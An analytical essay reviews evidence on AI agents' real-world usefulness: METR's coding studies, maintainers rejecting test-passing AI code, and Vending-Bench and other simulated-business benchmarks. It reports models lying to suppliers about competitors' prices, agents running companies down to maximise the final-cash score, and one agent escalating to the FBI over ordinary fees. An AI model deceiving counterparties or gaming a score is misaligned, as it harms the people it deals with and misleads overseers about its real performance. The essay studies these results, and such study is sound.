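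The label "tacit knowledge or context" covers two kinds of knowledge that matter differently for agents. A developer may know that an odd function has to stay because an important user depends on it. A single sentence in the prompt would give an agent this local knowledge. She may also have a sense, which she can't fully explain, of which changes will cause trouble in two years. The trial couldn't separate the two. The effect of familiarity doesn't separate them either, because someone who knows the code well is also faster without help, and that alone leaves less time for AI to save.

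People may also leave knowledge unwritten because writing it down isn't worth the time. If a fix takes an expert 20 minutes and explaining the background takes 15, she has little reason to explain it. Café owners face the same problem when they hand over to an agent, although an agent that stays for a year would have more time to use what they explain.

METR started a second study in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. Negative figures here mean that AI saved time:

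| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR also considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. The study therefore lost many of the tasks and developers for which AI would have saved the most time.

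METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it considers its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. In a progress report that month, METR (2026) wrote a little more strongly that the new data suggest a material speedup from recent models.

Asking people directly also has problems. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about the speed and value of their work with AI. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value. The two can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as a nonessential dashboard. Developers in the first trial thought they had become faster when they had become slower, which is another reason to doubt such estimates.

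None of the newer results isolates the effect of unwritten knowledge. If developers really have become faster, the reason may be that models make fewer mistakes, or that agentic tools such as Claude Code can search a project and find written context that nobody had pointed out. Either change could speed up developers without making it any easier for a model to obtain what only the developer knows.

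### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR also had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the developer trial. The tasks had originally taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and found that all of them needed more work before a maintainer could accept them.

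Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and two had other code quality problems. One had passed even though it did not do its main job correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four.

Tacit knowledge explains this failure less well than it might seem. METR checked each task and believed that none required private information. Both projects are well documented, and their developers discuss everything in public. An agent that forgot to write documentation could have seen from the rest of the project that it was expected. METR thought that project-specific prompts with good examples might close some of the gap. If they did, the agents would have been missing local knowledge or a reminder, not years of experience.

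The 2025 comparison was small, and its reviewers didn't maintain the projects. METR (2026) therefore asked four active maintainers of the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects to review 296 pull requests written by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which automated tests grade the solutions. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written the code.

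The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that their projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its attempts accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI code that passed the tests.

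The maintainers rejected a third of the human code, which suggests that part of their judgment is tacit, or at least personal. A complete set of written rules should have led to much closer agreement with the earlier decisions. Other causes are possible, since the issues were old, standards may have changed, and the maintainers didn't have their usual automatic checks. They also rated about 85% of the human code as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so the disagreement was mostly about final details.

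The AI code failed for more varied reasons. Some of it ignored the project's standards, which a better prompt might fix. Some broke other parts of the project or didn't solve the problem, and tacit knowledge isn't needed to explain those failures. METR doesn't claim that the models can't pass review. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human contributor would usually revise the code. METR suspects that similar gaps exist in benchmarks of other work, including a version of GDPval, which tests office tasks.

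Models' scores with maintainers rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than their scores on the tests, but this result is fragile. When METR included only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the improvement was mainly in code quality, where unwritten standards probably matter most.

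*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post, questioned whether the acceptance rates were rising. A commenter objected that the newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5 and that many users had noticed a jump in quality with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Those users' impressions are not measurements, but the complaint that such results quickly become outdated is fair.

A newer test suggests that the problem remained in mid-2026, at least for hard tasks. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, recruited more than 20 maintainers from 36 open-source projects to build a benchmark called FrontierCode. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), the maintainers turned the judgment they use in reviews into specific grading criteria. Some criteria cover faults that would make them reject the code, such as poor performance or changes beyond the scope of the task. Others cover style and readability,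 which wouldn't necessarily stop them from accepting it. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the best model on the hardest group of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%. That group was chosen for its difficulty, so the score isn't comparable with METR's and is weak evidence about routine work.

When Cognition made the benchmark, experts were able to put much of their unwritten judgment into words, but Cognition says that each task took more than 40 hours to make. A café owner is unlikely to spend that long writing down what makes a good bread order, and the criteria for one order might not help with the next.

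## Vending-Bench: running a simulated vending machine

Researchers can score an agent in a simulated business by the money it has at the end, so they don't need written criteria for every decision. They can also give the same business to many models and run each one several times. Backlund and Petersson did this in February 2025 with a simulated vending machine, and their company has since tested more than 60 models on a harder version.

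### The original design

The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate the machine. The machine had twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones.

Ordering goods took several emails and several days. The agent used a search engine to find out which products sell well in vending machines and which wholesalers were nearby. The wholesalers were real companies, but OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote their replies to the agent's emails overnight, using information about each company from the internet. To place an order, the agent had to state the products, the quantities, the delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods arrived in a storage room a few days later, and the agent received an email saying so.

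The agent could operate the machine only by sending written instructions to a second agent, which stood in for a human helper and could stock the machine, set prices and collect cash. Each action took between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The agent could also skip to the next morning, when it received a sales report and any new email.

A formula played the part of the customers. For each product, GPT-4o chose a reference price, the number of units that would normally sell in a day at that price, and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. The simulation then calculated:

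daily sales = normal sales × price effect × day and month × weather × variety

The last factor increased sales when the machine had a good range of products and could cut them by up to half when it had too many. The simulation added random variation to sales and capped them at the machine's stock.

Suppose a can of soda costs the agent $1, sells 10 units a day at the reference price of $2, and has an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent raises the price by 10% to $2.20, sales fall by 15% to 8.5 cans and the daily profit rises from $10 to $10.20. At $2.40, sales fall to 7 cans and the profit drops to $9.80. The agent never saw the numbers in the formula, so it could only find the best price by trying several and comparing the results.

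The model received the latest 30,000 tokens of history and had three tools for notes: a scratchpad, a store for looking up facts by label, and a database for finding notes with a similar meaning. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model was meant to get five runs, most of which took five to ten hours. The score was the agent's net worth, which counted its cash, the cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

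### What the first models earned

| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day memory filled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) | not applicable |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
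| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Four of the nine models lost money on average, and every model's worst run ended below the $500 it had started with. Results also varied widely between runs of the same model, which the averages don't show. Gemini 1.5 Flash made a good profit in one run and failed within a few days in the other four.

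Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human on average, but the comparison is weak. The person had never seen the task and stopped after 67 simulated days, while Sonnet's runs seem to have averaged about 124 days, judging by when its sales stopped and how far into the run that was. The extra days don't explain all of Sonnet's lead, since it gained about $14 a day and the person about $5.

Much of Sonnet's wealth was unsold stock, though. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one finished with more than $500 in cash. In Sonnet's most valuable run, the agent kept ordering new products when the machine ran low instead of restocking it from storage. The person finished with about as much cash as Sonnet.

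Backlund and Petersson expected people to be much more consistent than models. Their participant thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely no matter how many times they played. That is plausible, but it is one person's estimate of their own ability.

In its best run, Sonnet did the analytical part of the job well. It tracked the remaining stock, average daily sales and bestsellers, and it noticed that sales rose on weekends. The person missed the weekend pattern but tried to negotiate prices and bought a wide range of items to see what would sell.

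### How the runs collapsed

The typical collapse started with a misunderstanding about a delivery. After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it told its helper to stock the machine, even though the goods could arrive later in the day. The helper reported an error because the items weren't in storage. Waiting, or checking again the next morning, would have been enough, but the agent looked for some larger problem and spent much of the remaining run trying to solve it.

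In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent failed to stock the machine and wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the task. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to imaginary executives and announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging $2 a day, the agent reported the charges to the FBI as cybercrime. When reminded to continue, it replied only that the business was dead. By its own count, it had lost $24 and still had $476, which was plenty to start again.

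Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. In its worst run, o3-mini tried to find someone who could resolve the problem, then spent about 1,300 messages describing its actions instead of calling the tools, so nothing happened in the business. Gemini 1.5 Pro concluded that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storage room once, before the goods arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It emailed him every day, shortening its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second.

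A few runs recovered. In one, after about 245 messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock and realized that the goods had arrived. It then had the machine stocked and sold some of the goods.

These runs failed because the agent kept its first explanation when better evidence arrived. In the repair formula from earlier, r was close to zero for this kind of error. The first mistake looks like missing local knowledge, since nobody had told the agent what time deliveries came. But a person who didn't know this would probably have checked again, and the models had surely read about late parcels. The email confirming the delivery also contained the missing fact. The growing alarm in the messages may also be a case of self-conditioning, but nobody tested that here.

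When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, its sales didn't increase. The agent seemed to get stuck skipping from one day to the next, apparently because it no longer faced the pressure of losing money.

### Was memory to blame?

On average, all the models eventually stopped selling, and memory is an obvious possible cause. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. This fits the earlier evidence on long contexts but conflicts with Mittal's results for shortened histories. However, only two of GPT-4o mini's five runs with the standard memory made money, and when results vary that much, one or two lucky runs could determine which memory size looks best.

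Vending-Bench also compares the day each model's memory filled up with the day its sales stopped. The correlation was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The paper takes this as evidence that growing input could not be the only cause of the decline.

The correlation is based on only nine pairs of averages, and one of them, Gemini 2.0 Pro's, largely determines the result. That model stopped selling on day 25, long before its memory filled on day 111. Its average and worst results are identical, which suggests that its row may describe a single run. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation rises to 0.81.

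Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that a full memory causes sales to stop. An agent that writes little each day takes more simulated days to fill its memory, and it may also make its first serious mistake later. The two dates would then be correlated even if neither event affected the other.

Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled. The input stops growing once the memory is full, so growing input can't easily explain a collapse that comes weeks later. Forgetting is harder to rule out. The agent starts to lose old messages when its memory fills, so if forgetting caused the collapses, sales should stop after that point, as they did for seven of the nine models.

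The logs of the failed runs are better evidence against forgetting as the cause. For most models, the memory took more than a month to fill, so an email about a delivery a few days away should still have been visible when the agent misread the situation. The agents also made little use of notes, which could have protected them from forgetting. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never read one back. Agents with a small memory used the note tools no more than agents with a large one. The person used the scratchpad for suppliers' addresses and account numbers, which an agent would need once they had dropped out of its memory.

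### A harder year

Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, followed Vending-Bench with *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but the run now lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt first. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The suppliers are much less helpful. Some quote unreasonable prices or use bait-and-switch tactics, and even honest suppliers try to charge as much as they can. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. Andon Labs based these changes on its experience with real vending machines.

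Andon Labs now scores the agent by its bank balance at the end of the year and tells it so in the instructions. Unsold stock doesn't count, so an agent can no longer look successful by filling its storage room. Andon Labs also added better tools for notes and reminders.

Because of these changes, scores from the two versions can't be compared. A balance of $5,000 in the new test may reflect a better model, the longer run or the reminder system. Scores within the new version can be compared more reliably, as long as the setup stays the same.

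The harder suppliers also change which abilities matter, since an agent could remember every order and still lose money by trusting the wrong company. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Andon Labs found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before receiving the order details, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each and energy drinks for $6.

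### The scores so far

Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged just over $8,000, well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at just under $5,500. The record has almost doubled since then. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three more models in late September. These are the main results up to that point:

| Model | Average final balance | Reported margin |
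| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | ± $1,346 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | |

Opus 5 set a record in July 2026, beating Opus 4.7 by only $245. Both scores have margins of error of more than $1,000, and each model had only five or six runs, so the order of the two could easily be due to chance. Astra leads Opus 5 by more than $4,300, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

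Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the record-setting models and found that the best score rose by $822 a month. A line through records can only go up, and it leaves out models that did worse than their predecessors. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, in May, did much worse than the previous Opus and Sonnet models and also lost to GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 likewise made about $1,900 less than Opus 5.

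Success at other long tasks doesn't guarantee success at running a vending machine. Fable 5.1 roughly matched Astra on ExeWorldBench, but Astra made almost three times as much money in the vending machine test. The scaffolds differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that running the machine depends on something besides carrying out many steps correctly.

The balances also exclude model fees. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year costs about $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting those fees reduces Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381. An owner would probably care more about which model was less likely to have a bad year than about this difference.

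Some high scores also involved deceit, so the money an agent makes is not a pure measure of how well it plans. Andon Labs caught both GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 lying to suppliers about the prices competitors had offered, although it says Astra never lied.

### Solo scores and Arena scores

Reports disagree about how Opus 5 earned its $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), it earned the money over a year of competition with other models. That would make it a result from Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents run machines at the same location. The agents can start price wars, trade or cooperate, but each gets its own score.

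The $11,182 actually comes from the solo test. Andon Labs lists $11,181.87 for Opus 5 on its solo leaderboard, and its September post repeats the figure in a chart of solo results. TechRepublic's own article also suggests this, since it says that GPT-5.6 Sol won the competition. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, gives balances for July's Arena games of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

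Competition lowers the scores. In September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 in the Arena, 27% less than it made alone. Grok 4.7 earned 25% less and Opus 5.5 earned 12% less. An Arena score also depends on the opponents, so a model could earn more one month because it faced weaker competitors. The solo test is therefore better for tracking progress over time. The Arena shows whether an agent can adjust its plans when a rival cuts its prices, though only roughly, because there were just four games in September.

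### How much better could an agent do?

Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn $206 a day for 302 days, for a total of $62,212, or about $62,700 with the starting $500. The remaining 63 days presumably allow time to find suppliers and learn what sells. Astra's average profit of about $15,000 is roughly a quarter of the estimate. If the record kept rising by $822 a month, it would take almost five years to reach the estimate from Astra's score, but the rise may not stay that steady.

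Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rounds the estimate to $63,000 and describes it as skilled-human performance. That description is too strong, because the figure is a calculation and nobody has shown a person achieving it. The only human result is the $844 from five hours with the easier version, which is very weak evidence of what an experienced vending machine operator could earn in a year with dishonest suppliers.

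If the estimate is roughly right, the missing money could come from better coherence, better analysis or better bargaining.

Coherence probably explains less of the gap than it did in 2025. Andon Labs says that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. The margins on the leaderboard support this. If one of a model's five runs had ended with nothing, then even if the other four had been identical, the standard error would be 25% of the model's average and the standard deviation would be 56%. The largest margin among the ten leading models is Opus 5's, at 19% of its average. So whether the margins are standard errors or standard deviations, none of the ten can have had a run that ended with an empty bank account.

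That is a big change from the first test, in which every model had a run that lost money. But the problem hasn't disappeared everywhere, as Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35. A steady agent can also repeat a small mistake for months, such as underpricing its bestseller, and still finish with a respectable balance.

Bargaining clearly makes a difference. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying about $1.20 for a can of cola, half of what GPT-5.1 had paid for soda. But lower costs can raise profit only so far. Astra makes about $41 a day after the $2 fee. If its goods cost half of what it sells them for, halving that cost would raise its profit to about $62 a day on the same sales, and getting the goods for free would raise it to about $84. Cheaper goods would also let Astra lower its prices and sell somewhat more, but under these assumptions its profit would still be far short of $206.

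The rest would have to come from analysis, meaning the choice of products and prices. Red Bull was the top product in Sonnet's best run in the original test, selling six or seven cans a day. If all twelve slots of that machine sold seven units a day, an agent would need to make about $2.45 on each unit to earn $206 a day. That is a lot for a soft drink, so a successful agent would probably have to find more valuable products, or combinations that sell much faster. This is only a rough guide, because demand in the newer test may be different.

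In the original simulation, a formula determined what customers bought, and an agent could learn the formula's main features by changing one price at a time and recording the sales. This takes patience and sound statistics more than a shopkeeper's tacit knowledge of what people want. Spotting a dishonest supplier may be closer to a tacit skill, but a language model wrote the suppliers' emails in the original test, and a trick that works on a model might not work on a wholesaler with 20 years in the business.

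Andon Labs could find out how much each ability matters by giving the same agent different kinds of help. In one set of runs, the agent would start with every supplier's lowest acceptable price. In another, it would see the numbers in the demand formula. If its profit rose most with the price list, its main weakness would be bargaining. If the demand figures helped more, its main weakness would be working out what to sell. If neither helped much, the agent would be planning badly even with the facts it needed.

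## Other simulated companies, from startups to supply chains

A vending machine involves only a few kinds of decisions. In 2026, researchers built simulations of businesses that involve more. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has agents run a startup that does contract work, and *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has them run a company that sells software subscriptions. Teams at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, built three simulations of trade from real marketplace data. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an agent can open up to four online stores. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), it runs a store that buys each item only after a customer has ordered it, and in *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), it runs a wholesale shop that sells to several countries. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) puts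 six agents in charge of the farms, roasters and retailers in a coffee supply chain.

| Simulation | Business and length | Runs | Hidden from the agent | Baseline | Best model | Made money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YC-Bench | Contract startup, 1 year | 12 models × 3 | Which clients understate the work | A rule that always takes the best-paid job | Claude Opus 4.6: $1.27M from $200,000 | 5 of 12 models, on average |
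| CEO-Bench | Subscription software, 500 days | 16 models × 3 | Customers' price limits and satisfaction, rivals' plans | Fixed rules: $15.76M | Claude Fable 5: $12.63M from $1M, best run | 3 of 16 models, best run |
| E-Commerce Bench | Online stores, 365 days | 18 models × 5 | Suppliers' lowest prices, which suppliers cheat, demand | The starting stake | GPT-5.6 Sol: ¥1.43M from ¥100,000 | 15 of 18 models, on average |
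| MerchantBench | Online store without stock, 365 days | 8 models × 2 scaffolds × 3 | Demand, chance of refunds and bad reviews | Three novices: ¥217,610; fixed rules: ¥24,480 | Qwen3.7-Max: ¥59,460 from ¥3,000 | All 8 models, on average |
| Business Arena | Cross-border wholesale, 30 days standing for a year | 15 models × 10 | True demand, which rumors and suppliers to trust | Expert-designed strategy: $436,195 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: $188,488 from $80,000 | About half of all runs |
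| CoffeeBench | Coffee roaster, 90 days | 8 models × 3 | Other firms' plans, which farm delivers late | Fixed rules: $3,163 profit | Claude Sonnet 5.5: $15,925 profit | 7 of 8 models, on average |

The last column mostly reflects how hard the designers made each game. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor from their simulation, the game became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. MerchantBench starts the agent with so little money that even simple rules multiplied it by eight. Comparing an agent with a person or a set of rules playing the same game is more informative.

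The models also differ in age. YC-Bench dates from April, and GPT-6 Astra has since earned almost twice as much as Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench 2. Of the six, only the latest version of CoffeeBench includes Astra.

### Notes that agents wrote and ignored

In YC-Bench, the agent starts with $200,000 and eight employees, whom it can't fire. It picks jobs from a marketplace, assigns staff to them and collects the fee for each job finished on time. A late job costs it 35% of the advertised fee. Finished jobs unlock better-paid ones, but they also raise the pay of everyone who worked on them, so the payroll keeps growing. Repeated jobs for one client build trust, which can halve the work that later jobs require.

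About a third of the clients offer attractive fees, then at least triple the work once the agent has accepted, which makes the deadline nearly impossible to meet. The model sees only its latest 20 turns, so it has to write down which clients did this. Unlike in Vending-Bench, the scaffold puts the notes into the prompt at every turn, so the agent can't lose information it has written down, though it may fail to write it down in the first place.

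Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million. GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million with less than a tenth of the model fees, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. According to He and colleagues, only these three models consistently finished with more than their starting capital. All three found one or two good clients early and stayed with them.

He and colleagues call note-taking the strongest predictor of success. The top three models wrote between 2.7 and 10.6 notes per 100 turns, while all but one of the others wrote fewer than one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the exception, wrote 4.6, more than GLM-5, but lost about half its money. The rank correlation between note-taking and final funds is about 0.66 for all 12 models, but only 0.33 for the nine outside the top three. Stronger models may also tend to take more notes, in which case note-taking would explain less of their success.

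What the agents wrote probably mattered more than how often they wrote. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never recorded a client to avoid, even though it had been warned in its instructions that some clients were unreliable and told which command shows each client's record. Half of the models took jobs from trap clients more often than if they had chosen at random.

Taking on too many jobs at once was another common failure. Suppose the whole staff can finish a job in four days, and each job is due ten days after the agent accepts it. If the agent accepts two jobs together, each gets half of the staff's time, and both are done on day 8. If it accepts three together, all of them finish on day 12, two days late. The agent would meet all three deadlines if it accepted each job only after finishing the previous one.

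Sonnet 4.6 worked on seven jobs at a time on average, and once on 16. In one run, it wrote down a correct formula for checking whether the staff could meet a deadline, and a rule to do one job at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them. Sonnet had worked out the rule itself, and the rule was in the prompt when Sonnet broke it, so neither missing knowledge nor forgetting can explain the mistake.

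The instructions were partly to blame, though. They included advice to run several jobs at once when possible and to start a second job before letting time pass, but also an explanation that employees split their time between jobs. Given this conflicting advice, the three best models averaged 1.5 to 2.5 jobs at once.

Grok 4.20 also failed to act on its own notes. It noted that its money would last only another month, then, with six days of money left, took a job from a client for whom it had never completed one. Gemini 3 Flash took almost no notes. It repeated the same four commands every turn and accepted 12 trap jobs, all of which failed. Yet it never went bankrupt, and by following this crude routine it averaged $394,000, more than Grok earned with good analysis that it ignored.

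Giving models a longer history did not reliably help. Of four models that He and colleagues tested with different amounts of history, three did best with 30 turns and GPT-5.4 did best with 20. All four did worse with more history than that, much as GPT-4o mini did with more memory in Vending-Bench.

### Working out what customers want

In CEO-Bench, the agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the company's cash after 500 days. It writes Python programs to query the company's database, set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients.

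Each simulated customer has a highest acceptable price and a minimum quality that rises with the price. The customer subscribes if both of these conditions hold:

price ≤ the customer's limit

perceived quality ≥ the quality the customer requires at that price

The customer repeats this comparison at every renewal. The agent sees only subscriptions, cancellations, support records and posts on a simulated social network, not the customer's limit, required quality or satisfaction. Customers fall into 26 groups, and each group responds differently to each advertising channel. The agent can find some of these groups only by paying for market research.

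These hidden conditions also change during the run. Customers' tastes drift, the economy goes through cycles, and competitors raise the quality that customers expect. Part of this increase is a response to the agent's own improvements. If the agent has improved its product by 10 points, the competitor's response raises expectations by 2 to 5 points. When cancellations rise, the agent therefore has to work out whether its price is too high, its servers are overloaded or a rival has improved.

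The best agents wrote programs to forecast their income. On day 231 of its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 grouped customers by when they had joined and which plan they had bought, then counted how many in each group had recently renewed. Among early customers, 3% had cancelled on one plan and 71% on another, and the more recent customers on that second plan had all left. Opus applied these rates to the customers due to pay the following week and calculated a range for the company's income.

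Claude Fable 5 went further on day 469, with a program that grouped customers by billing date, projected each group to the end of the run, and compared outcomes under different renewal rates. One scenario included a plan to cut costs if most customers left. The central forecast for final cash was $12.60 million, and the run ended with $12.63 million. The company already had $12.59 million when the agent made the forecast, which makes its accuracy less impressive.

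Forecasts made early in a run are a better test. Each week, Chen and colleagues asked agents to predict how much cash they would have four weeks later. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three weaker models. These two models also spent a larger share of their advertising money on the channels that worked best for each group. This suggests that they had learned something about the hidden rules, although a comparison of five models can't show how much that knowledge contributed to their profits.

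Even the leading models were unreliable. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy, including one of Fable 5's three. Chen and colleagues rank models by their best run, which favors erratic models. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. A model that succeeds in a third of its runs on average has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

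The score also rewards agents for running the company down. In their best runs, Opus 4.8 and Sol both built a large customer base and then let it fall to zero well before day 500. This makes sense if only the final cash counts, but it would leave a real owner with a company that has no customers.

A simple set of rules beat all the models, finishing with $15.76 million. The rules keep prices fixed, concentrate advertising and product development on a few customer groups, and adjust server capacity to recent use. The result shows that the models missed a profitable strategy that a short program could carry out. It doesn't show that fixed rules would do better in an unfamiliar market, because Chen and colleagues chose the settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, whereas an agent had to learn the market during the run it was scored on. They list no human result for comparison.

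The score also depends on the scaffold. Fable 5 in Claude Code and Sol in Codex earned less and took far fewer turns per simulated day than they did in the researchers' own minimal scaffold. Chen and colleagues suspect that the coding scaffolds' instructions focus too much on software engineering.

They also shortened the game to 50 days, and every model they tested finished with less than $1 million. They conclude that models are weak even at short-term goals. Investments in this simulation pay off late, though, so there may have been little profit for anyone to make in 50 days.

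### Learning from earlier orders

E-Commerce Bench tests whether an agent bargains better with a supplier it has dealt with before. Each supplier has a hidden minimum price for each product, which stays the same all year. If an agent has bought an item for ¥110, the supplier will accept ¥110 again, so the agent should open the next negotiation at that price or lower.

Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat orders from honest suppliers. They measured how far each order's price exceeded the best price the agent had already obtained, then compared the average with what it would have been if the same prices had come in a random sequence. The ratio of the two averages is 1 if experience made no difference. An agent that pays ¥110, ¥115 and then ¥120 gets a worse ratio than one that pays the same three prices in reverse.

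Only two of the 18 models had a ratio below 1: Qwen3.8-Max-Preview at 0.83 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0.92. The median was 1.37, so most agents tended to get worse prices after getting a good one. This looks like a failure to learn on the job, and weak note-taking may explain part of it. The scaffold deleted old messages, including past prices, but kept the agents' notes, and agents used only about 2% of their tool calls for those. However, suppliers also opened each negotiation with a new quote, and Fan and colleagues couldn't separate the possible causes. They belong to the team that develops the Qwen models, so independent confirmation of Qwen's lead would be useful.

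A model could make money without bargaining well. GPT-5.6 Sol had a ratio of 1.22 and gave 18% of its purchasing budget to fraudulent suppliers but still earned more than any other model.

Feedback in MerchantBench comes with different delays. An agent sees immediately when a supplier raises a price or withdraws a product, but learns much later that customers are returning a product or leaving bad reviews. A product can therefore look like a success for weeks while it damages the store's rating. Meanwhile, every new order uses up cash, because the store pays its supplier before it receives the customer's money. In the runs that Shi and colleagues examined closely, GPT-5.6 Sol traced bad outcomes to the responsible product and replaced it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro left such products on sale after refunds.

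Three people also played the full simulated year, and they ended with ¥217,610 on average. The best combination of model and scaffold reached 27% of that. None of the three had run an online store before, so their lead can't have come from experience running one. They had presumably shopped plenty, which may have helped them guess what sells.

The people's profit margin was 35%, lower than in most of the agent runs, but they handled 9,442 orders, almost three times as many as the busiest combination of model and scaffold. As their cash grew, they moved on to more expensive products, while several models stayed with cheap ones. They also kept working all year, whereas many agents gradually stopped. Effort alone doesn't explain the gap, because in the simpler of the two scaffolds GPT-5.6 Sol made 7,257 tool calls, close to the people's 8,311, and ended with less than a fifth as much money.

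Memory sometimes made agents perform worse by preserving their mistakes. In one run, Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. It kept removing them, and its range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the end of the year as day 285. It stopped adding products on day 282 and noticed the mistake only after day 285 had passed.

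### Evidence that agents did not use

Pan and colleagues wrote several trading strategies for Business Arena that use only information an agent could see. Their best strategy finished with $436,195, more than twice the best model's average. It keeps updating its estimates of demand and profit for each product and country, then moves money to wherever they are highest.

The models missed this profit in several ways. Qwen 3.7 Max spent only 22% of its starting capital on stock and left the rest idle, although the shop cost $200 a day to keep open. MiniMax M3 spent more, but on products that hardly sold. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, kept reinvesting its income and spent about twice its starting capital on stock over the run.

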